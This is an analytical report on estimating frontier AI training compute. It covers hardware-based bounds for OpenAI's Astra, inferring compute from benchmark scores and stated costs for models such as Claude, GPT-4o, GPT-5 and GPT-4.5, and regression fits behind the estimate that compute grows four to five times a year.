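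In a widely repeated remark, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", almost certainly meaning 100,000 GPUs installed in NVLink72 server racks. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) takes him to mean 100,000 racks, despite its own headline. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that many racks would hold 7.2 million, far more than the 400,000 GPUs that the same article says are planned for whatever comes next.

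The training dates are only slightly clearer. *GPT 6*, a page that collects reports about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was "training right now" at Abilene, Texas, and that he hoped the model would be the best in the world. He didn't name the model, and the page's claim that it was GPT-6 is a guess. If the guess is right, Astra was released less than six months after he said this, although training may have begun well before March. Artificial Analysis gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so at least some of the training must have happened after that.

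No outside estimate of Astra's training compute appears to have been published as of early October 2026. The table below therefore gives bounds, not an estimate of the actual run. It assumes 100,000 Blackwell GPUs running for 60 to 180 days, each with a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit and twice that in 8-bit.

| Running time | 16-bit, 30% utilization | 16-bit, 40% | 8-bit, 30% | 8-bit, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
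| 60 days | 3.9e26 | 5.2e26 | 7.8e26 | 1.0e27 |
| 120 days | 7.8e26 | 1.0e27 | 1.6e27 | 2.1e27 |
| 180 days | 1.2e27 | 1.6e27 | 2.3e27 | 3.1e27 |

The totals range from about 4e26 to 3e27 FLOP. Running time accounts for a factor of three of this range, the number format for a factor of two, and utilization for only 1.3. The number of chips is given as "more than 100,000", so it could be higher, but every extra 10,000 would raise the totals by only 10%.

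The upper end requires 40% utilization in 8-bit, about double what Meta's figures imply for Behemoth. Reinforcement learning could also lower the total. If OpenAI ran pre-training at 35% utilization for 60 days and reinforcement learning at 12.5% for another 60, both in 16-bit, the total would be 6.2e26 FLOP. But Blackwell racks suit reinforcement learning better than H100 servers, because they link 72 GPUs closely enough to hold a very large model in their shared memory.

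Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4, but the published facts don't prove it. At 35% utilization in 16-bit precision, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would pass 5e26 FLOP after 66 days, and GPT-4.5 probably trained for longer than that on slower chips. OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest run gives a weaker lower bound, because the size of GPT-4.5's run is so uncertain. The statement does bear out Epoch AI's 2025 prediction that the next flagship after GPT-5 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

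Even less information is available about other recent runs. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. It had therefore published no higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or for anything xAI had trained on Colossus 2, the successor to its first cluster. The capacity of these sites is easier to estimate than how much of it their owners have used for training. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026. At 2.1e25 FLOP a run, Fairwater Atlanta could perform about 4.8e26 FLOP in a month, roughly the amount used to train Grok 4.

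## Inferring compute from test scores and costs: Gemini Ultra, Claude and GPT-5

For many closed models, outsiders have neither parameter counts nor a usable report about the chips used in training. But developers publish test scores, and executives occasionally say roughly what a model cost. Estimates based on this evidence are weaker than operation counts or hardware estimates, but there is little other evidence for several models that matter to the growth trend, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

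### Reading compute off a test score

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-shaped curves, called sigmoids, to this relationship. On these curves, scores start low, climb, and flatten out as they approach 100%. The paper tested the curves by withholding the larger models' results and predicting them from those of the smaller models. Combined scores on two broad collections of questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, were fairly predictable.

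Benchmark imputation runs this relationship backwards. Epoch AI used it for its June 2025 list of large models, in four steps:

1. Collect scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA (difficult science questions), both for models with known training compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid of score against compute to the known models.
3. Find the point on each curve where the score equals the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
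4. Take the median of these readings across all the benchmarks.

If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a simple version of the curve is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

where d is the point at which a model scores 50% and a is the steepness. Solving for x gives the third step:

x = d + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a curve of the same form, also with a separate difficulty and steepness for each benchmark, but replaces compute with a general measure of capability.

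Small differences in score imply large differences in estimated compute. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, for models above 1e24 FLOP. A score that is three points too high would therefore inflate the estimate by a factor of 1.8 (calculated here). On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain is about 17 points, so the same error would inflate the estimate less, but the trend is much noisier.

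Scores near a benchmark's ceiling are nearly useless for estimating compute. A sigmoid is only about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so a one-point error in the score shifts the logarithm of the estimate about five times as far at 95%. Taking the median over many benchmarks partly protects against a single saturated test.

Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute behind new ones. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curve only to models whose compute is known and that are at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

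### How far off the estimates are

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared its estimates with the true figures. The table below shows three of the comparisons, with the last column calculated.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6x too high |
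| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5x too low |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.0. If compute grows 5x a year, a factor of 2.2 equals about six months of growth and a factor of 5.0 equals a full year. Epoch AI calls such estimates "fairly speculative", which seems right given that it lists only seven comparisons. The 2.2 is their simple average (checked for this report), so one large error moves it a lot. Five of the seven estimates were too high. The worst was for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model that performed unusually well for its compute.

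Errors for closed models are probably larger. The test used models with well-documented training, but the method is meant for models whose developers may have better data and techniques than those used for any model in the fit. Some of the "known" compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI cites Mistral Large as an example of a model with known compute, but its figure for that model is an estimate based on training cost.

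### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Scores are more useful in combination with other evidence. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model in the family that Google announced in December 2023, Epoch AI combined benchmark imputation with estimates from hardware details to reach 5.0e25 FLOP. Its list gives only the combined figure, but the hardware side is easy to sketch. One report had Google using 14 pods of 4,096 TPU v4 chips (Google's own AI processors), and another had it using 77,000 chips. With the smaller cluster and the chip's 16-bit peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s:

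57,344 chips × 275 trillion FLOP/s × 40% × 92 days × 86,400 seconds = 5.0e25 FLOP

The 92-day figure was calculated backward from the total compute. If training ran on either cluster for 60 to 120 days at 30–50% utilization, the total could be anywhere from 2.5e25 to 1.1e26 FLOP. Some independent analysts prefer an estimate of 8e25.

Test scores can narrow that range because their errors have a different source. A wrong report about the number of chips doesn't affect how well the model answers questions. If the hardware and test-score estimates are about equally reliable, the natural way to combine them is to take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a hardware estimate of 8e25 FLOP and a test-score estimate of 3e25 would combine to 4.9e25. If each estimate were typically off by a factor of 2.2 and the errors were independent, the combined estimate would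 typically be off by a factor of about 1.7.

### From dollars to FLOP: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". He added that its training hadn't involved any larger or more expensive model. Comments from Anthropic suggest a similar cost for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February. Epoch AI has a formula for converting training compute into dollars, and turning it around gives compute from cost:

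training compute ≈ (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The table applies it to H100s running at 16-bit precision. The prices fall within the $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour range that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. The totals are calculated.

| Cost of training | Price per H100-hour | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $3.00 | 30% | 7.1e24 |
| $20 million | $2.00 | 30% | 1.1e25 |
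| $40 million | $2.00 | 40% | 2.8e25 |
| $80 million | $1.50 | 50% | 9.5e25 |

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. Spending $20 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 30% utilization gives the bottom of that range, and $80 million at $1.50 and 50% comes close to the top, although other combinations would also fit. Much of the spread comes from the vagueness of "a few" in the reported cost. Epoch AI's later model table, which runs to June 2026, lists a single figure of 3.3e25 FLOP. This is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, so it is no more precise than the range.

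Epoch AI imputed 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from test scores, and the later table lists 2.7e25. Both figures are consistent with Amodei's remark, but so is almost any figure within a ninefold range.

The remark is better evidence for an upper limit on the models' training compute than for the actual amount. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, a run of 3.8e26 FLOP would cost about $530 million, and even at $1.50 and 50% it would cost $320 million. Both figures are far above the "few tens of millions" in the remark.

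This reasoning assumes that the stated cost covers only chip time for the final run, at market rental prices. Anthropic may have paid less, or used other companies' chips with a different cost per operation. Training in 8-bit could double the totals. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large, 1.1e25 FLOP, is less uncertain because it used a known training cost and the prices of a specific GPU provider, Scaleway.

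Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, has no stated cost and no usable imputation. Epoch AI's 2025 list gives it 1.5e26 FLOP, based on a comparison with other models. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, that Opus 4 was a larger model and almost certainly a larger run, and that it might have been on the scale of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. This gave a range of 5e25 to 2e26, from which Epoch AI chose a value in the upper part. The later table has no figure for Opus 4 or for Claude Sonnet 4, which the 2025 list had at 5.0e25. A guess based on relative size adds no evidence about the growth trend, because it already assumes how developers scale up their models.

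### Where imputation breaks down

Imputing compute from scores is unreliable because the relationship between the two isn't stable. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024, used 9.3e23 FLOP according to Epoch AI. It scores 131 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 129 for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and used about 40 times as much compute. Estimating Phi-4's compute from its scores, using a curve that passed through the Llama model, would give a figure roughly 40 times too high.

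Epoch AI did not impute a compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model was newer than those whose compute it had imputed and algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. It still judged from the model's scores and Google's resources that the training run probably used more than 1e25 FLOP.

Training compute is harder to infer from test scores for reasoning models. They learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of working before they answer, so their scores also depend on how much computation they do during the test. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's figures for the two are 3.5e24 and 3.3e24 FLOP. R1 scored 6.7 points higher than V3 on the capabilities index with 6% more compute. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 3.6 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B with nearly five times the compute.

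Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. The estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. If it is about right, a curve fitted to non-reasoning models would overstate a reasoning model's compute roughly tenfold, far outside the error range in the leave-one-out test. Epoch AI therefore gave no compute figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and listed them only as probably above 1e25 FLOP.

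Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly under 1e25 FLOP. It judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 probably used more than 1e25 FLOP, because people preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had more computing resources.

Imputed figures also can't serve as evidence about the link between compute and test scores, because they are calculated by assuming that link. Epoch AI tells users to filter them out when studying it. Similar care makes sense when estimating growth rates, because if scores improve partly through better algorithms, imputed figures will show compute growing even when it isn't.

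### GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 without saying how much compute it used to train the model. Epoch AI imputed a figure of 3.8e25 FLOP, and allowed a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP in a separate study of OpenAI's spending. The later model table has no figure for GPT-4o.

A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* argues for about 1e26 FLOP instead. OpenAI reportedly had three buildings in Goodyear, Arizona, with 100,000 H100s in total. If a building with 32,000 H100s, there or elsewhere, was ready in time, it could have produced 1e26 FLOP in three months at 40% utilization, for about $140 million. This suggests OpenAI could have afforded such a run, but not that it carried one out. Some analysts guess from GPT-4o's price that it has around 100 billion active parameters. If so, 1e26 FLOP would require 167 trillion training tokens (calculated here), five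 times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro two years later. A figure in the middle of Epoch AI's range would require far less data.

GPT-4o gives some idea of the size of the base model that OpenAI might have used for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6e25 FLOP to train and grades the figure "Speculative". Any such total depends on an assumption about how much reinforcement learning OpenAI added to pre-training, and published ratios vary enormously. According to Epoch AI, most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. The table below shows how 6.6e25 FLOP would divide at different ratios.

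| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Pre-training (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5e25 | 0.07e25 |
| 30% | 5.1e25 | 1.5e25 |
| 100% | 3.3e25 | 3.3e25 |

If GPT-5 used as much pre-training compute as Epoch AI imputes to GPT-4o, its post-training compute would be 74% of its pre-training compute. That would be high by 2024 standards but not implausible. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used in post-training for reasoning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and GPT-5 came out eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

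The ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute affects the total less than the base model's compute does. Going from almost no reinforcement learning to as much as pretraining only doubles the total, whereas the two estimates for GPT-4o differ by a factor of 2.6. If GPT-5 started from a base model trained with 1e26 FLOP and used the same amount for reinforcement learning, its total would be 2e26 FLOP.

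### Two figures for GPT-4.5

In June 2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, almost the same as its figure for GPT-5. But Epoch wrote in its September 2025 newsletter that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. It added in a note that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. These statements can't all be right, since 6.4e25 FLOP would cost only about $90 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization.

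Epoch AI's later table lists GPT-4.5 at 3.8e26 FLOP, graded "Likely", which is nearly six times the earlier figure of 6.4e25. The table doesn't explain the change, but Epoch AI probably switched from using test scores to using hardware. The earlier figure was imputed, and Epoch AI says in its study of OpenAI's spending that it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and running time than about its FLOP.

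The old figure of 6.4e25 FLOP is hard to reconcile with that hardware evidence. Even with the low estimates of 40,000 H100s and 90 days, it implies utilization of only 21%. The new figure would require 100,000 H100s for 111 days at 40% utilization, which is within the range of estimates but towards the upper end. At $2 per H100-hour, the new figure would cost about $430 million at 50% utilization or $530 million at 40%. That is roughly what the newsletter's note suggests, although its main text uses $200 million for pre-training as an illustration. Even $200 million would buy about 1.4e26 FLOP, more than twice the old figure.

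Less direct evidence also suggests a large run. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which points to a model with far more active parameters. The newsletter article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* inferred "possibly 10x more" compute than GPT-4o from OpenAI's remark that each order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. Ten times the imputed figure for GPT-4o is exactly 3.8e26 FLOP, though this may be a coincidence. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the run needed more compute than any one cluster had, so the company trained across several. Epoch AI's chip numbers could therefore be too low, since they are based on a single site in Arizona.

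The scores were probably misleading in this case because GPT-4.5 was so much larger than the models used to check the method. The largest of those was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP, so the check did not cover runs ten times that size. GPT-4.5 was also not a reasoning model, so it missed the gains that later models got from a little extra training. The much smaller reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scores higher on the capabilities index with about an eightieth of the compute.

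So 3.8e26 FLOP is the better figure for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 very likely used less. That isn't certain, because the hardware evidence for GPT-4.5 is consistent with anything from 9.2e25 to 7.0e26 FLOP, and GPT-5 could plausibly have used 2e26. The later table lowers Grok 3 from 4.6e26 to 3.5e26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could have done in 102 days at 40% utilization. The GPT-4.5 figure is only 9% higher and both are graded "Likely", so it is unclear whether GPT-4.5 used more compute than Grok 3.

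The correction to GPT-4.5's figure raises OpenAI's apparent growth rate from 1.8x to 4.4x a year. Both rates are calculated here, from GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

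## Statistical fits behind the figure of four to five times a year

A growth rate calculated from two models depends heavily on the estimate for each, as the revision to GPT-4.5's showed. Fitting a line through many models reduces this dependence. The figure of four to five times a year comes from a May 2024 study by Sevilla and Roldán for Epoch AI, which used 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found growth of 4.4x a year from only 98 estimates, also starting in 2010.

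The method is a log-linear regression. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the regression looks for the line that comes closest to the data:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × release date

The slope b is in orders of magnitude per year, so the annual growth factor is 10^b. A slope of 0.61 corresponds to 4.1x a year. Sevilla and Roldán estimated confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples from their list of models, with some models appearing several times and others not at all, and fitted a line to each. The spread of the resulting slopes gives the interval.

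In a later version of the list, training compute for the notable models of 2023 ranges from 4.9e16 FLOP for PeptideBERT, a small biology model, to 5.0e25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a billionfold difference. A line fitted to data this scattered can give a precise average growth rate but still predict any single model's compute poorly.

### Results by sample

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
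|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top 10 at release | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
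| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

Most of the intervals are at the 90% level, but Epoch AI labels those for top language models and Meta as 90% in one part of the study and 80% in another. If 80% is right, the 90% interval for top language models would be about 2.7x to 8.2x (calculated here, assuming normally distributed errors).

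The rows agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. GPT-4 appears in almost all the samples that could include it, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta make up much of the top 10. An error in the compute figure for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra would therefore affect several rows.

Language models are the exception, at 9.5x a year, because they started far behind. OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8e19 FLOP in June 2018, a month after an image model, ResNeXt-101, had used nearly 500 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 used more compute than any earlier model of any kind. Language models' compute could grow faster than the rest of the field's only until they caught up, and the fit for the top 10 bends downward around June 2020, to 5.0x a year. That rate is uncertain, because an alternative fit that allows a sudden jump in 2020 matches the data equally well and gives 6.7x.

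Sevilla and Roldán also checked whether growth had changed since the 2022 study. Using only models released after February 2022, they estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. The central estimate is close to the old one, but the interval covers doubling times from three months to 20 months. It is wide mostly because the period is short. The uncertainty of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the release dates, and 27 months is about a sixth of the full period. Having fewer models widens the interval further. The result is consistent with the long-run trend, but also with a severe slowdown or a large acceleration.

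### Kinks and the AlphaGo systems

Fitting a straight line assumes a constant growth rate. Sevilla and Roldán compared this fit with three alternatives: a kinked line, whose slope changes at some date; a broken line, which can also jump up or down at that date; and a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps speeding up. They compared the fits mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter. Lower is better, and a gap of more than ten usually counts as very strong evidence for the model with the lower score.

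For all notable models, none of the alternatives fit clearly better than the straight line. For the top 10, the kinked line scored 201.5 against the straight line's 222.4 (lower is better), and it fit better in every bootstrap sample. It puts the change in growth rate at January 2018, though any date from late 2016 to mid-2019 is plausible, and estimates growth of 4.2x a year after the change.

A second test, cross-validation, gives weaker support for the kink. The researchers fitted each line to nine-tenths of the models and measured how well it predicted the rest. The average squared error was 0.51 for the kinked line and 0.53 for the straight one. Adding the kink therefore did little to improve predictions for individual models, though there is still good evidence that growth at the frontier was slower after 2018 than before.

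The fits in this comparison leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind described in October 2017. Sevilla and Roldán excluded them because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, and because their totals were far above anything else at the time. The growth rate after the break depends on that decision and on the type of line:

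| Fit to the top 10 | AlphaGo systems excluded | AlphaGo systems included |
|---|---|---|
| Kinked line | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| Broken line, with a jump | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

The two systems came out just before the break, so they raise the line at that point. On a kinked line, the second segment has to start where the first ends, so a higher start makes the climb to the 2024 models less steep. A broken line can drop after 2017, so the two systems reduce its slope much less.

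Epoch AI reports growth of 3.3x a year when the AlphaGo systems are included, and calls the kinked line the best fit in that case. But the broken line scores better on the study's main criterion, at 195.1 against 201.4 for the kinked line, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote. The broken line gives growth of about 4.4x a year. The 3.3x figure still shows how much two models can change the estimate in a sample this small.

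The compute figures for the AlphaGo systems have also changed. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's later list of notable models puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, roughly 300 times less, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20. The list includes no explanation for the change, but the new figures may leave out the simulated games. By the new figures, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model on the list at its release, and including it would make little difference to the trend.

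### Did growth slow down?

Several earlier studies covered shorter periods and found very different growth rates. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 11.5x a year, from 15 systems released between 2012 and 2018. Lyzhov then argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. That claim compared GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, so it would not hold under the revised figure. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about ten months for the largest models from 2016 to 2022, or 2.3x a year, but warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

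*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) made the most detailed case for a slowdown. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took Epoch AI's data and kept the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line fitted them much better than a straight one, with a BIC gap of 32. He suggested that companies were becoming reluctant to pay for larger models because each increase in scale brought a smaller gain in performance. He also cited the time between OpenAI's GPT models, which had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

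Epoch AI replied that it could reproduce a similar result with its own definition of the frontier, but objected that Lohn's sample is more sensitive to outliers. It described his rule as "within 10%" of the previous record, which is far stricter than the rule he used. The objection still has some merit under his actual rule. Lohn doesn't mention removing the AlphaGo systems, and if he kept them, a model released after October 2017 would have needed about 2e22 FLOP to qualify. Very few models in the next two years used that much.

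The main disagreement is about what the slowdown means. Sevilla and Roldán think developers in the early 2010s were using much less compute than they could have, and increased it quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Training runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed dedicated clusters and better chips, so growth fell to a pace developers could sustain. Sevilla and Roldán say they aren't confident in this explanation. Their explanation implies a single drop in the growth rate, whereas Lohn's suggests that growth should keep slowing as costs rise.

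Later models fit the single drop in the growth rate better. Epoch AI's estimates imply growth of 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the same as the fitted rate for 2018 to 2024. GPT-5 came about 880 days after GPT-4, so the gap between versions didn't double again, although version numbers are a weak guide to compute. But Lohn was right that developers would struggle to keep up the pace of the 2010s. The fitted rate for frontier models released before June 2020 was 6.9x a year. If that rate had continued from GPT-3, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 6e27 FLOP, 12 times the estimate for Grok 4 (calculated here).

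### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

As a further check, Sevilla and Roldán started from GPT-3 and asked what their growth rates would have predicted for the largest models that came later. GPT-4 came out 2.80 years after GPT-3, so at 4x a year the prediction is:

3.1e23 FLOP × 4^2.80 = 1.5e25 FLOP

The table repeats this calculation for both rates and adds Grok 4, which was released after the study. All figures except Epoch AI's estimates were calculated for this report. The study's own predictions differ slightly because of rounding.

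| Model | Years after GPT-3 | Predicted at 4x | Predicted at 5x | Epoch AI's estimate | Growth implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.80 | 1.5e25 | 2.8e25 | 2.1e25 | 4.5x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3.53 | 4.1e25 | 9.0e25 | 5.0e25 | 4.2x |
| Grok 4 | 5.11 | 3.7e26 | 1.2e27 | 5.0e26 | 4.2x |

All three estimates fall between the two predictions. This is weaker evidence for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, because both models were in the data used to fit the growth rates. Sevilla and Roldán therefore repeated the exercise with rates fitted only to models from before GPT-3, which were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the frontier. These rates predict 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 2e25 to 2.8e26 for Gemini Ultra (calculated here). Both ranges contain the estimates, but the second spans a factor of 15. A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted the rough scale of these models but could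 not have narrowed the growth rate to 4x or 5x a year.

Grok 4 is a better test because nobody had an estimate for it in May 2024. Its estimated training compute is close to the 4x prediction and less than half the 5x prediction. But the estimate is rated Speculative, so it isn't enough to determine which rate is right.

Starting from GPT-3 also helps the projection match the estimate for GPT-4. When Google's PaLM came out in April 2022, it was the largest language model on Epoch AI's list, at 2.5e24 FLOP. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from PaLM would have predicted about 1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, half the estimate. The actual rate between the two models was 9.5x a year (calculated here). Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-setting models because these reflect unusually expensive projects more than the general trend.

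### The current figure

The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard gives growth of 5x a year since 2020 for language models that were in the top 5 at release. Another Epoch AI page gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth for frontier models over the same period at 4.8x a year, which is effectively the same. Compounded over five years, the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of nearly eight.

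Epoch AI has refitted its growth trend for notable models of all kinds, using 428 models from 2010 to September 2025. The headline on Epoch's web page gives growth of 4.4x a year, but the results table gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The two figures probably come from different updates, and both are slightly higher than the 4.1x in the 2024 study.

The dashboard is dated November 2026, but the data behind its trend may end earlier. Epoch AI describes the total rise since 2020 as a factor of about 10,000. Starting from January 2020, growth of 5x a year would reach that factor after 5.7 years, in September 2025, and about 60,000 by November 2026 (calculated here). The 10,000 figure is rounded, but it fits with Epoch AI's public record, where the largest model is still Grok 4, from July 2025.

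Starting a fit in 2020 may also raise the figure slightly. In the 2024 study, language models caught up with the frontier around mid-2020, but the interval for that date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. If they caught up as late as December 2021, the fit includes almost two years of catching up.

### Models that drop out

A regression on compute can include only models with a compute estimate, and Epoch AI's list of 428 models has no entry for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven models on the list came out after Grok 4. Most of them are open, and the largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 1.5e25 FLOP, 3% of the figure for Grok 4. These omissions probably pull down the recent trend for the sample of all notable models, because the missing models are likely to be larger than those that remain.

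The rules for what counts as notable could instead make growth look faster than it was. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the database's criteria, a model can now qualify if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of that of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. It can also qualify with over 5,000 citations, but new models haven't had time to collect that many. Recent models are therefore more likely than older ones to be on the list because of their cost rather than their influence.

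Sevilla and colleagues expected their preference for large recent models to have the opposite effect, because the largest models in their data were growing more slowly than the rest. The net bias is hard to work out, but it matters less for the top 5 or top 10, since a run that large would meet the cost criterion anyway.

The number of listed models released each year also rose, from five in 2010 to more than 60 in 2023. The largest of 60 models will usually be further above the average than the largest of five, even if the typical model hasn't changed. This may explain some of the difference between 5.3x for the top 10 and 4.1x for all notable models, and that part would reflect a bigger field or better record-keeping as much as faster scaling.

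### Why a top 5 can't show a decline

A model enters the top-5 sample only if it is larger than the fifth-largest model before it, so the threshold can't fall. If every developer switched to smaller training runs, none of the new models would qualify, and the fitted line wouldn't change. A slowdown would show up mainly as a lack of new entries.

No known training run is larger than Grok 4's. This could mean that growth has paused or that developers have stopped publishing enough for anyone to estimate their compute. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its largest run yet points to the second explanation, but Astra can't be included in the sample without a compute figure.

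### Errors shared between models

The bootstrap measures how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample. It treats each model as independent evidence, but many are not. PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM are versions of one model, and all appear on Epoch AI's list at 2.5e24 FLOP. GPT-4 Turbo is listed at 2.2e25 FLOP, almost the same as GPT-4. The estimate for Grok 4 also depends on the one for Grok 3.

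Sevilla and colleagues tried to allow for errors by multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two before every fit. That range is narrower than the factor of three that Epoch AI now allows for a Confident estimate. The method also doesn't capture errors that many estimates share, which don't tend to cancel out over many models as random errors do. Compute is well documented for GPT-3 and most other large models of 2020, but the estimates for many of the largest models since 2023 are based on similar guesses about utilization and running time.

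If all the estimates from the second half of the period 2020 to mid-2025 were too high by a factor of two, and the models were spread evenly over the whole period, a fit would show growth of 5x a year when the true rate was 4.1x (calculated here). If those estimates were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be 6.0x. Neither error would widen the bootstrap interval, because every resample would contain the same error. The published interval of 4x to 6x is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in the growth rate.

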